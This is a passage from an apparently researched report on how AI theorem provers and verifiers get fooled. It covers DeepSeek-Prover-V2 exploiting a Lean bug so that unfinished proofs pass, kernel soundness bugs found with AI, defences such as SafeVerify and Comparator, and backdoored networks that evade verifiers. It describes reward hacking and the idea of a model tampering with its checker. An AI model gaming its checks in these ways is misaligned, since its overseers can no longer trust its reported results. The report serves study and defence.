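Auguste Poiroux missed the same gap while looking for it. He rechecked all the proofs that DeepSeek had released for the miniF2F benchmark, using his own tool with Lean 4.9.0, and reported no problems. Five minutes later, Pietro Monticone pointed out that one of them contained "apply?". Poiroux's tool had also relied on Lean's messages.

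Participants could reproduce the silent failure only in Lean versions up to 4.12.0, whereas Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the bug lasted until 4.20.0. The two accounts may describe different parts of the problem. In version 4.15.0, "apply?" still left a placeholder, but checking tools could detect it. Poiroux wrote that the discussion would not have happened if DeepSeek had used 4.15.0. However, changing versions is a lot of work, because old proofs stop compiling. When another participant moved the miniF2F proofs to version 4.19.0, 73 failed, mostly because library theorems had been renamed.

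### How many proofs were affected

DeepSeek released 439 miniF2F proofs, and "apply?" appears in one of them. All the others passed a stricter check, although one needed more memory than a laptop had. The faulty proof is meant to show that n non-negative numbers with product 1 have a sum of at least n. This follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which the proof leaves to "apply?". As posted in the thread, that step also seems to contain the division mistake from the previous section. The exponent 1/m is computed with natural-number division, so it is 0 for m greater than 1, and the inequality becomes the claim that the average of any m numbers is at least 1. If so, the step was false, and "apply?" could not have found a lemma to prove it.

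George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, checked the 49 proofs credited to the large model and reported in June 2025 that all were valid. But he also found two of the formal statements were much easier than they should have been. After he corrected them, the model's score was 47 out of 657, and *Goedel-Prover-V2*, the paper on a rival prover, uses that figure.

It is less clear whether the small model really solved its 13 extra problems. The two printed proofs are wrong, and nobody in the thread reports checking the other eleven. Without all 13, the small model would have solved 10 problems when writing directly, close to the 11 it solved when it reasoned first. That similarity is consistent with most of the 13 proofs being false but doesn't prove that they are.

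DeepSeek later revised the paper. According to GasStationManager, a forum participant who wrote one of the checking tools, DeepSeek acknowledges in the new version that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and says that the large model's outputs do not show this behaviour. He doubted the claim about the large model because DeepSeek had removed the faulty miniF2F proof from its released files and changed a figure in a table of the large model's results from 18 out of 18 to 17 out of 18. He concluded that the large model had written the proof.

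The caption of that table in the original paper suggests a different explanation. DeepSeek collected its results on this half of miniF2F during an earlier phase of training, when a general-purpose model split each problem into steps and a 7-billion-parameter prover filled them in. DeepSeek used the large model only on the problems still unsolved, which added two solutions, both in a different category. The faulty proof therefore probably came from a small prover too.

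If that is right, a prover was using the loophole before the final stage of reinforcement learning, and the paper's heading overstates that stage's role. In the earlier phase, called expert iteration, DeepSeek added every proof that Lean seemed to accept to the examples for the next round. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems in every round, and each proof earned a reward of 1 if the checker accepted it and 0 otherwise. The small model's direct mode learned from the proofs of the earlier phase. The "assume(false)" trick spread through AlphaVerus in the same way.

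### Did the model find a bug in Lean?

Jason Rute, a regular on the forum, wrote that the miniF2F proof was probably a case of an AI agent "finding and exploiting a bug in Lean". At first he called it a soundness bug, meaning an error that lets a checker accept a false statement as proved. Patrick Massot objected that the term refers to the kernel, which had not accepted the proof. He thought the main fault was in DeepSeek's pipeline, which never checked whether the kernel had accepted it. Rute withdrew the term and later apologized for being too sensationalist, but he thought that few Lean users check anything beyond Lean's own messages and its list of axioms.

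Thomas Zhu at first blamed the program that DeepSeek used to run Lean and thought the universe error was a coincidence. The next day he found that Lean 4.9.0 itself printed nothing, even in an ordinary build of a whole project. He took back much of what he had written and said the small model did seem to have discovered the bug.

Both sides have a point, since there were two faults. Lean's front end should have reported an error, and the developers have since fixed this. DeepSeek's script should have checked that the theorem existed. In Lean 4.9.0, requesting the theorem's axioms would have been enough, because Lean reports an error if no theorem has that name. But Massot's objection is relevant to how much damage the fault could do. The theorem was never in the environment, so no later proof could use it. A false theorem accepted by the kernel would have been far more serious.

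The evidence that the model learned to use the bug, rather than hitting it by chance, is indirect but fairly good. Neither fault works alone, because "apply?" triggers a warning and the universe error is an error. This also explains why the model didn't use "apply?" for everything, as Rute had asked. Cardinal.toNat has no obvious place in a problem about a table of 1s and −1s, yet the small model used it often. But the function has legitimate uses in counting problems, so the model may have picked up the habit there first. A count of how often "apply?" and Cardinal.toNat occur together at each stage of training would settle the question, but DeepSeek has not published one.

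*LeanTree* (2025), a paper on proof search, likewise suggests that the small model learned the trick and the large one didn't, and that this may explain why the small one did better on problems with cardinal numbers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues go further, writing that provers trained with reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". One case can't show that provers will exploit any loophole, and only one of the 439 released proofs used this trick, although the checker would presumably have accepted it on many of the miniF2F problems too.

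### Proofs that rely on more than the kernel

In the DeepSeek case, the kernel never checked the proof. A kernel can also correctly check a proof that relies on an extra axiom, but the result is then only as reliable as that axiom.

The tactic "native_decide" is the most common source of such axioms. It proves statements that a computation can settle, for example that a large number is prime. Normally the kernel carries out the computation step by step, which can be very slow. With "native_decide", Lean compiles the computation into machine code, runs it, and accepts the answer through an axiom that compiled code gives the right result. The trusted base then includes the compiler as well as the kernel.

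The compiler is much larger than the kernel, and a programmer can tell it to replace a function with a faster version without proving that the two agree. If they don't, the compiled program can return "true" where the definition gives "false". Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that such replacements, and bugs in the compiler itself, have already led to proofs of "False". The Fermat "proof" from Trail of Bits, mentioned at the beginning of this report, belongs to this class because the kernel correctly checked that its conclusion followed from an axiom that trusts compiled code.

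Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks forbid "native_decide" or restrict it carefully. A ban does little harm in competition mathematics but more elsewhere. SafeVerify, a checking tool that permits only Lean's three standard axioms, rejects even a "native_decide" proof that 2 + 2 = 4. It would also reject the formalized algebra result from the beginning of this report, which depends on compiled computations. For such work, a checker can at best report that the result depends on the compiler.

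A benchmark can also accidentally give the prover an axiom. Benchmark files usually state each problem as a theorem with "sorry" in place of the proof, and Lean adds that theorem to the environment as though it were proved. A prover working in the same environment can then "solve" the problem by citing the unproved theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks instead use Lean's "proof_wanted" keyword, which states a theorem without adding it to the environment. Listing the axioms a proof depends on would also expose the citation, because "sorry" introduces its own axiom.

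### What each defence leaves open

The simplest defence is to ban suspicious words. *LeanTree* rejects "apply?" by default, and Bursuc and colleagues likewise searched for "assume" and "sorry". Such a ban stops only known tricks, and nobody was banning "apply?" before May 2025. A participant in the thread proposed a Lean setting that would forbid new axioms for the rest of a file. Another participant, Mario Carneiro, replied that this would work "until the tool learns" to turn the setting off.

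Checking the list of axioms a theorem depends on is much stronger, and it would have caught all three known DeepSeek proofs. Rute stressed that a proof passes only if Lean prints the list and the list contains nothing beyond the three standard axioms, because a search for forbidden axioms would find none in an error message either. But the command that prints the list can also have bugs. While investigating the DeepSeek proofs, Zhu found that Lean 4.19.0 could report that a theorem depended on no axioms when its proof was only a placeholder. A universe error again triggered the bug, though the cause was different. Lean did print the error in this case, so a script that also rejects every file with errors would be safe. Each check catches the bug that the other misses. Zhu recommended using both but called the combination ad hoc, since a prover might find a bug that gets past both.

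Neither check detects a change in what the theorem means. Deming Xu showed this in the thread with a file that redefines the notation for square roots so that √x means x, and then proves that √2 = 2. Lean prints no errors, and the proof needs no axioms, because the theorem now means 2 = 2. The agents described in the previous section edit the statement itself, but this file leaves its text unchanged, so a word-for-word comparison with the original would not reveal the change.

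Another defence is to run the proofs through the kernel a second time. The program lean4checker does this by reading them from the compiled file, where they are already in the kernel's language. This catches theorems added to the environment without a check. However, Zhu found that it reported no errors in the DeepSeek proofs. The theorem was missing from the compiled file, so lean4checker had nothing to recheck.

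The checker therefore has to be given the theorem that the submission is meant to prove. SafeVerify takes two compiled files, one with the trusted statement and a placeholder for its proof, and one with the submission. It looks for the theorem in the submission, compares the statements in the form passed to the kernel, checks the axioms and rechecks the proof with the kernel. For the faulty miniF2F proof, it reported that the theorem was "not found in submission". For Xu's file, it reported that the submitted theorem was not the required one. Rob Lewis's autograder for students' homework also compares submissions with a reference, and it detected the missing theorem.

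Rute called for a standard tool of this kind, supported by the Lean community and strict enough for people who try to cheat, for example to win a prize for solving a problem. The community has since released Comparator, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe as a trusted evaluator that permits only a conservative set of axioms and rejects tactics such as "native_decide". They say it would not deal with problems like the "apply?" bug, which they place below the level of tactics. This is doubtful, because the bug leaves the expected theorem missing, and any tool that looks up the theorem by name will detect that, as SafeVerify and the autograder did.

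A comparison is only as reliable as the trusted copy. For the miniF2F proofs, GasStationManager seems to have made the reference files from DeepSeek's own solutions by replacing each proof with "sorry". He noted that this was safe only if DeepSeek had added nothing before the theorems. His check was good evidence that the proofs were complete, but it could not have detected a statement that DeepSeek's model or staff had changed. Tsoukalas had the advantage of maintaining the original PutnamBench statements. He also read the proofs alongside the informal problems and found two statements that were too easy, which comparing formal files cannot reveal. These tools would also miss an error in the kernel unless they use a second, independently written kernel.

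The remaining gap is in the computer that runs the check. A Lean file can start other programs while Lean is processing it, so Xu pointed out that a model could in principle tamper with the checker and make it report success. Zhu thought this very unlikely, because such code would not be in the training data. Alex Meiburg disagreed, saying that the underlying language models had certainly seen Lean code that interacts with the operating system, and that AI agents had already altered tests they were failing. Zhu accepted the criticism. Nobody in the thread knew of a prover that had tampered with its checker. A cautious evaluator would still process the model's file on an isolated machine and run the comparison somewhere the file can't reach.

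In another thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Rute asked DeepSeek to recheck the proofs behind all its benchmark claims and report any changes in the scores. Rechecking corrects the scores but not the model, which has already learned from the proofs that the old checker accepted. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore recommend the strictest possible verification in the reward code as well. As Xu noted, this requires more complicated code and perhaps slower checks, and at DeepSeek's settings it would apply to 8,192 proofs in every round of training.

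## Errors in proof kernels and numerical verifiers

Every check in the previous section ultimately relies on the kernel. Comparator's documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, lists the kernel's correctness among its assumptions. A soundness bug, which causes a false statement to be accepted as proved, does the most damage in the kernel because one false theorem can usually be used to prove any statement.

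Suppose a bug lets someone prove that 0 = 1, and let P be any claim. Define a rule that assigns the statement "5 = 5" to 0 and P to every other number. If 0 = 1, the rule must assign 0 and 1 the same statement, so P is the same statement as "5 = 5" and must be true. The same argument also proves the opposite of P. Logicians usually start from False, a proposition that no sound system can prove, and Lean lets a user derive any other statement from it in one step.

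The Fermat "proof" from the beginning of this report works this way. Trail of Bits had Lean compute the same short piece of text twice, once by its logical definition and once in compiled code. The first result was empty and the second was not, so an empty text equalled a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from that contradiction. The list of axioms used in the proof revealed the problem, but a bug in the kernel itself does not show up in that list.

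A proof of a false theorem yields a proof of False only if somebody can also prove the theorem's negation, which is easy for 0 = 1. Mathematicians can't catch a false answer to an open problem by comparing it with known theorems, because it contradicts none of them.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1. Ramana Kumar's AI-assisted Lean "disproof", mentioned earlier, appeared on 25 July 2026. It contained no placeholders and depended on no axioms. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

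On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in Lean's kernel, reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and included it in version 4.32.2, which has the same date. In a security advisory of 2 August, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), Brossard told users that no stable release had the fix yet. This seems to be a mistake, since VulnCheck's entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), lists 4.32.2 as unaffected.

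The bug was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. An inductive type defines a kind of data by listing the ways to build it, and it is nested when the type being defined occurs inside another type. For example, a tree might be a node that holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites a nested definition, here by replacing "list of trees" with an auxiliary type, and it checked only the result. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its values used, the rewriting dropped the argument supplied for that parameter. An ill-formed argument therefore went unchecked and could later be used to prove False.

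Ordinary Lean code can't trigger the bug, because the front end performs the check that the kernel was missing. An attacker has to write a metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean, that passes the definition straight to the kernel. The error was in the kernel's code and doesn't affect the logic it implements.

Nanoda did not have this bug, according to the Lean Language Reference, although it accepted the proof. According to the postmortem by Lean's developers, which skybrian quotes, nanoda did check the part that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept one kind of ill-formed expression. The proof had such an expression in that part. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report, but the version that accepted the "disproof" was older.

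Brossard took the episode as evidence that rechecking with an independent kernel had not been sufficient. This is true of the version of nanoda that accepted the proof, but an up-to-date version would have rejected it. The developers concluded that rechecking still works if users keep both programs current, because an attacker needed two different bugs.

Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had only just become available. According to a later account, Kumar knowingly used the bug and published the "disproof" as a playful part of launching his company. If so, it was a deliberate demonstration and not a case of a model cheating. Also according to this account, anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could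 find the trick.

### Kernel bugs found with AI

The Collatz bug was one of several found with AI models in 2026. In March, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. This doesn't show that Lean's kernel was sounder, because the model did not get equally good expert tips on the two systems. The bugs found in Lean's kernel since July make it less likely that it was. The bug Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol involved a definition that referred to a variable outside the context where it existed. The Lean Language Reference notes that this bug did not affect people who checked proofs with Comparator.

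Both the Collatz bug and another that the developers fixed in August affected them. Five of the twelve kernel changes that Lean (2026) lists for version 4.33.0 fix definite soundness bugs. Two of these bugs could let a false proof pass Comparator unless the user also ran an external kernel. Exploiting the other three required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, which Lean's developers already regard as unsafe.

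Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, closed three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all three with the company's internal models, according to Lean (2026).

| What went wrong | Effect on other kernels |
|---|---|
| The kernel stored earlier comparisons in a way that made later answers depend on their order | nanoda caught both of the exploits that an OpenAI agent wrote |
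| A test of whether something is a proposition returned "no" when it should have rejected the input | nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| A counter in Lean's runtime overflowed and corrupted memory | none, if the kernel doesn't use Lean's runtime |

The second bug was a small slip in the kernel that made it possible to prove False. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. For example, one proof that a whole number exists might use 0 and another might use 1. If a program could read the number back out of a proof, these equal proofs would give 0 and 1, so 0 would equal 1. The kernel therefore restricts reading data out of proofs, but the faulty test let some inputs bypass this restriction.

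All three bugs require a deliberately constructed input, so they hardly matter to a mathematician who writes her own proofs. They are a problem for people who check proofs from untrusted sources, which now includes anyone who trains a model on a proof checker's verdicts. Brossard quotes Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, as saying "This is going to keep happening" because AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel bugs.

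The same release added precautions against undiscovered bugs. For instance, the kernel now checks the rules it generates for computing with a new type. The release also requires a recent version of GMP, because older versions contain errors that can make Lean unsound in rare cases. GMP is an outside library that Lean uses for very large numbers, and such software is part of the trusted base along with the kernel's own code.

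### Independent and verified kernels

*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post on the Collatz case, mentions that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants besides Lean. The most practical defence is to check a proof with several independently written kernels, since a false proof then has to get past all of them. With nanoda as the second kernel, this would have stopped one of Selsam's first two bugs but not the other.

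Since January 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena has made such comparisons systematic. It runs each kernel on valid proofs that it should accept and on invalid ones that it should reject. One of the invalid ones, described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, reproduces the Collatz bug. The official kernel from Lean 4.28.0 accepts it, and the current one and nanoda reject it. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 kernels, written in languages from Rust to COBOL, with these results on 97 invalid proofs:

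| Result | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Rejected all 97 | 15 |
| Accepted none, but declined, crashed or ran out of time on some | 12 |
| Accepted at least one | 9 |

The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean were among the 15. Over half of the wrong acceptances involved nested inductive types, as did the Collatz bug. A perfect score only means that a kernel has none of the bugs the tests cover, but the tests do prevent old bugs from returning unnoticed. Running a second kernel also takes little processor time now. The fastest one rechecks Lean's whole mathematical library in about a minute, while the official one takes 34 minutes.

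The Arena has another 30 tests without a correct answer, and the kernels disagree on many of them. These tests cover corner cases not known to be relevant to soundness. One Lean developer complains that Lean's logic has no complete mathematical definition and is in effect whatever the official kernel accepts. Kernels therefore lack a full formal specification, which makes it harder to say what a correct one would do.

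Mario Carneiro and others are working to prove the correctness of lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, with Lean checking the proof. By a theorem of Gödel's, Lean can't prove its own consistency, so the proof has to take Lean's rules for granted or assume something stronger. The project is unfinished, and nested inductive types are among the last parts without a proof. Until the proof is complete, lean4lean adds less protection than a fully independent kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as derived directly from the official kernel and likely to share some of its bugs, and according to the postmortem, it did have the Collatz bug.

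Other projects simplify what the kernel has to do. Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates inductive types into more basic definitions, so a smaller kernel can check them. It caught both exploits of the first bug in the table of September's fixes. Kumar's own solution is Candle, a verified checker he co-wrote. It implements the logic of HOL Light, an older proof assistant whose logic is much simpler than Lean's, so it can't check Lean proofs directly.

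### A bet on whether experts would notice

In 2026 two people with experience in formal methods bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated proof would fool the Lean community. Max, who has worked on formal methods for about eight years, bet that it would happen within a year, and Thomas, who writes metaprograms for Lean, bet that it would not. Max wins if somebody publishes a proof that meets these conditions:

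- It passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it.
- At least 48 hours go by before anyone discovers that it has a subtly wrong statement or exploits a bug in Lean.

Max's main reason is commercial pressure. Theorem proving is an ideal subject for reinforcement learning because a machine can check every answer, and models trained this way regularly learn to cheat. He suspects this may already have happened with Lean, since it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all of their bugs in a deliberate search or found some while trying to earn a reward. The Lean release notes attribute the three September bugs to adversarial testing, which suggests that at least those came from a deliberate search. Max also has a background in computer security, where attacks have even exploited the physics of memory chips, and he doubts that people can reliably spot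 a well-hidden trick by reading code.

Thomas agrees that Lean has more soundness bugs, and he expects models to exploit them, but he is counting on experts to catch the exploits. Lean's metaprogramming lets experts examine a suspicious proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel usually fails one of these tests. For example, if someone writes the malformed Collatz definition as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the kernel checks it. The commands an attacker needs are also distinctive and easy to search for. Comparator exports a proof as plain data that can't run code, so experts can inspect it safely. Thomas worries most about a small exploit in an enormous proof, and he says he has thought less about wrong statements.

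Kumar's "disproof" went unexposed for three days, but it is unclear whether it would have met Max's conditions, because the published accounts don't say when experts began to look at it. Max wins only if somebody discovers the flaw within the year, so a proof that fooled everyone for longer would count in Thomas's favour. A person could also plant a flawed proof on purpose, as Kumar apparently did, which would test the experts fairly but would not show that a model had cheated by itself.

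Proofs have since reached the size that worries Thomas. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean, which he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day. Nobody can read that much code in a day, or probably ever, so the confidence must rest on the kernels and on the much shorter statement of the theorem. The article reports no flaw, but if somebody finds one later, Max may well win.

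OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, announced in September, raises the other possibility in the bet, that the statement is wrong. De Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the proof passed checkers that members of the community had built themselves. But the same article reports a dispute over whether the theorem answers the original question, and checking the proof with more kernels cannot settle that dispute.

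### Neural-network verifiers and floating-point arithmetic

Soundness also matters for programs that verify neural networks. A typical task is to prove that a network will still put an image in the same class if every pixel changes by at most a small amount. MIPVerify, a well-known verifier, handles networks made of weighted sums and units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It translates the task into an optimization problem by writing each sum as an equation and each unit as a choice between two cases. A solver then searches for an image within the allowed change that the network would put in a different class. If the solver shows that there is none, MIPVerify certifies the original image as robust.

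These equations are about real numbers, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. Even simple sums come out differently. For example, the notes for Lean 4.33.0 include a machine-checked proof that 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3 in floating-point arithmetic.

Rounding errors are usually tiny, but a neural network can magnify them. Suppose one unit adds 16,777,216 to its input x, and the next subtracts it again. In real arithmetic the result is x. But the common 32-bit floating-point format can't represent 16,777,217, so if x is 1, the computer rounds the sum to 16,777,216 and the result is 0. A verifier that uses real arithmetic can correctly prove that the output is 1 whenever the input is 1, but the running network outputs 0.

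Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited floating-point rounding errors in neural network verifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). Starting from an ordinary trained network, they searched at the very edge of what a verifier would certify, where a rounding error is enough to change the answer, and found images that the network misclassified although the verifier had ruled out such errors. They also constructed networks that made a second, more approximate verifier give wrong results. The first finding is more relevant to everyday use because nobody had tampered with the network, but its practical harm is limited because a slightly larger change to the image would have fooled the network anyway.

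In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues went further and built networks with a backdoor, a hidden part that changes the network's answer when a particular pattern appears in the image. The weights in the hidden part differ so much in size that the solver, which also uses floating-point arithmetic, makes a rounding error and misses the backdoor. MIPVerify then certifies images as robust even though the pattern can push them into another class. The errors don't have to be near any edge, so this is a real danger for anyone who relies on a verifier to inspect a network bought from an untrusted supplier.

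The two papers describe different faults, although many of the attacks involve both. If the verifier's conclusion about the real-number equations is correct but the network computes something else, the specification describes the wrong object, like a theorem about a wrongly defined multiplication. If rounding in the solver produces a false conclusion about the equations, the verifier has a soundness bug. Exact arithmetic in the solver would fix only the soundness bug.

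Zombori and colleagues found that a very small random change to the weights disables their backdoor, but they expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence. They conclude that exact verification has to account for every detail of the network's computation, which makes the problem considerably harder. For example, two programs that run the same network may add numbers in different orders and get different rounded sums. A method that needs less computation is to calculate upper and lower limits for every intermediate value, always rounding the upper limit up and the lower one down, and to widen both by the largest rounding error the network could make. The resulting certificate also holds for the network as it runs, but the wider limits prevent the verifier from certifying some images that are in fact robust.

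## Whether stronger optimizers exploit specifications more

GenProg passed its tests mostly by deleting code, so even a crude search can exploit a weak specification. The kernel bugs of 2026, however, were found largely with the newest language models. An optimizer can be stronger because it has a more capable model, draws more samples, searches a larger set of candidates, or was trained on the checker's verdicts. These kinds of strength don't all affect exploitation in the same way.

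### Two probabilities

Suppose a system draws independent samples for one problem and stops at the first one the checker accepts. Each sample is an intended solution with probability p, an unintended one that the checker accepts with probability q, and otherwise a failure. The chance that the system stops at sample k with an unintended solution is (1 − p − q)^(k−1) × q, which sums over all k to q/(p + q). With p = 0.001 and q = 0.0001, the first accepted output is unintended about 9% of the time. Limiting the number of samples makes both kinds of acceptance rarer in the same proportion, so about 9% of accepted outputs are unintended whatever the limit.

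If each sample has probability q of being an unintended solution, the chance that at least one of n samples is unintended is 1 − (1 − q)^n, which grows with n. With q = 0.0001, the chance is 0.3% for 32 samples and 56% for 8,192. This chance matters most when p, the probability that a sample is an intended solution, is 0, because every accepted sample is then unintended.

A real benchmark contains both kinds of problem. If 50 problems have p = 0.1, another 50 have p = 0, and q is 0.0001 for all of them, then with 32 samples per problem the system solves about 48 of the first group and almost none of the second, and 0.4% of its successes are unintended. With 8,192 samples per problem, it solves all of the first group and has unintended successes on about 28 of the second, so 36% of its successes are unintended. The larger budget added successes mainly on problems that the system could not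 solve as intended, even though its behaviour on each sample was unchanged.

A more able model has a higher p, but it may also have a higher q. If p rises tenfold and q threefold, the 9% in the first example falls to 3%. If q rises tenfold and p threefold, it rises to 25%. The direction of the change depends on how hard the loophole is to find. Even a weak optimizer can delete a function or use a contradictory hypothesis, so extra ability mostly helps with the honest solution. Kernel bugs are so hard to exploit that q is practically 0 for a weak model, and only a strong model can have a higher q.

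A complete synthesis tool doesn't fit this model, because it doesn't sample. It returns a solution whenever one exists, and its algorithm determines which one. If that solution is the arbiter that never grants, a faster computer only returns it sooner. A stronger tool gives a different result only when it can handle a new specification or a larger system, and then the change is abrupt. For two clients, no one-state arbiter meets the specification, but the alternating arbiter meets it with two states. A tool that tries small systems first therefore stops there and never reaches the careful arbiter.

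### Larger sets of candidates

Fan Long and Martin Rinard directly varied the set of candidate patches in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*. They used two repair tools, SPR and Prophet, which draw on the same candidates but try them in a different order. SPR follows hand-written rules, while Prophet follows a statistical model of patches made by human developers. They used 69 defects from the GenProg benchmark, after excluding 36 that were deliberate changes in functionality.

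The standard search space covers the 200 statements most likely to be at fault. Long and Rinard also tried 100, 300 and 2,000 statements, and added two extensions. One lets the tools write more elaborate conditions, such as comparisons of two variables, and the other lets them insert more elaborate expressions. The combinations give 16 search spaces. For 24 defects, at least one of the spaces contains a correct patch, and the tools had 12 hours for each of these. The table adds up the results for PHP and the other programs, which the paper lists separately.

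| Tool and search space | Defects with a correct patch in the space | First accepted patch correct | First accepted patch wrong | No patch in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, standard | 19 | 15 | 7 | 2 |
| Prophet, largest | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| SPR, standard | 19 | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| SPR, largest | 24 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The largest space contains a correct patch for each of the 24 defects, but Prophet finds fewer than half as many correct patches as before. Of the patches it accepts first, 11 of 17 are wrong, up from 7 of 22.

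The extension for conditions shows why. At 200 statements, it brings no new correct patch into the space, but it lets the tools write many more conditions that happen to separate the failing tests from the passing ones. Outside PHP, the number of plausible patches that Prophet found in 12 hours rose from 2,564 to 10,968, and over all 24 defects its wrong first patches rose from 7 to 11. The extension raised the model's q but did not change p. Going from 100 to 200 statements, by contrast, brought correct patches for three more defects into the space, and Prophet's correct first patches rose from 12 to 15 while the wrong ones stayed at 7.

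Better tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. PHP has 8,471 tests, while the other programs have at most 773, and the tools found only tens of plausible patches per PHP defect, compared with hundreds or more for the others. Even so, the extension for conditions raised Prophet's wrong first patches for PHP from 3 to 6.

These results don't show that a stronger optimizer does worse, because the time limit stayed at 12 hours while the search space grew. The tools therefore searched a smaller part of the larger spaces, and in the largest one Prophet ran out of time on 7 defects. The comparison between the tools is fairer, since both had the same candidates and the same time. In the standard space, Prophet's better search order raised the number of correct first patches from 11 to 15 and lowered the number of wrong ones from 10 to 7. That order relies on information about what good patches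 look like, which is also a kind of strength, and here it reduced exploitation. The results also leave out the 45 defects for which no space had a correct patch, where p is 0 and any patch the tools accept is wrong.

*Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) studies the same effect in tools that synthesize a formula from a logical specification and a grammar that limits what the formula may contain. In each round, a learner proposes a formula that fits all the examples so far, and an oracle either proves that the formula meets the specification or returns a counterexample, which becomes a new example.

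A richer grammar contains more spurious candidates, meaning formulas that fit the examples by luck. In the earlier squaring example, where 2 must become 4, n² is the only candidate if the grammar allows only powers of n, but n + 2 and 2n become candidates too if it also allows addition and multiplication by constants. Padhi and colleagues prove that the number of spurious candidates never falls when the grammar grows, because every candidate in the smaller grammar is also in the larger one.

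They ran five tools with six grammars on 180 problems. Each problem was to find a loop invariant, like those in the Dafny example, that is strong enough to prove a claim about the program. All five tools failed on some problems that they could solve with a less expressive grammar. They also counted the rounds LoopInvGen took. On one problem it needed 19 rounds and 0.32 seconds with a simple grammar, and 88 rounds and 68 seconds with the richest. Over all pairs of successful runs on the same problem, the richer grammar made LoopInvGen slower in 65% of cases. The number of rounds rose in only 27% of those slower runs, so most of the slowdown came from the larger search.

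The spurious formulas slowed the search, but none became a final answer. The oracle checks every input, and any formula that meets the specification of a loop invariant proves the claim, so the specification leaves little out. Long and Rinard's tools had only tests and no oracle, so the same growth in spurious candidates produced wrong patches. Padhi and colleagues' remedy is to run the tool on several grammars at once and take the first answer the oracle accepts. This would be risky with a weak checker, because the first accepted answer might come from the grammar with the easiest loophole.

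### A small prover and a large one

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is the best-known case of a prover exploiting a gap in a formal checking set-up, and the smaller of its two versions did the exploiting. Its PutnamBench results also vary the budget. The table shows how many of the 658 problems Ren and colleagues originally reported as solved:

| Model and mode | 32 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
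| Small, writes proofs directly | 11 | 15 | 23 |
| Small, reasons first | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Large, writes proofs directly | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| Large, reasons first | 22 | 33 | 49 |

The small model's lead in direct mode over its own reasoning mode grows from 2 problems to 5 and then 12. The model with p = 0 predicts this if many of the extra proofs used the "apply?" gap, through which Lean printed no error for an unfinished proof. But the lead is only an indirect measure of the number of exploits, because direct mode may also have found some valid proofs that reasoning mode missed. People have confirmed only two false proofs among the small model's 23 successes in direct mode. Exploits would make up 57% of those successes if they included all 13 problems that the large model had not solved, and 9% if they included only the two confirmed cases.

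The large model's score was later corrected from 49 to 47, and *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a paper on a newer prover, uses the corrected score. A corrected count for the small model's direct mode would be more useful here, but the table above still uses the original one.

It would be wrong to conclude that small models exploit more. The two models differ in more than size:

- The large one started from DeepSeek's general-purpose model. The small one started from an earlier 7-billion-parameter prover, which already specialized in Lean.
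- DeepSeek trained the large one first, then trained the small one on outputs from the large one's reinforcement learning, and then ran reinforcement learning on the small one too.
- The large one could solve more problems honestly. The small one had more problems with p = 0, so it would have had a higher share of exploits even if q were the same for both.

Both models learned from the direct proofs that DeepSeek had collected earlier in training. If those proofs already contained the trick, the large model was trained on it but apparently didn't use it. Ren and colleagues noticed that the large model's outputs didn't contain Cardinal.toNat, the function that appears in both confirmed PutnamBench exploits.

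Later comparisons of provers can't show whether stronger provers exploit specifications more, because their scores are meant to exclude exploits. LongCat-Flash-Prover's developers checked that each proof was for the original theorem, to stop the model from "tampering with objectives". This is good practice for a benchmark, but the resulting scores don't measure how often each prover would have exploited a looser check.

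### Tests that contradict the task

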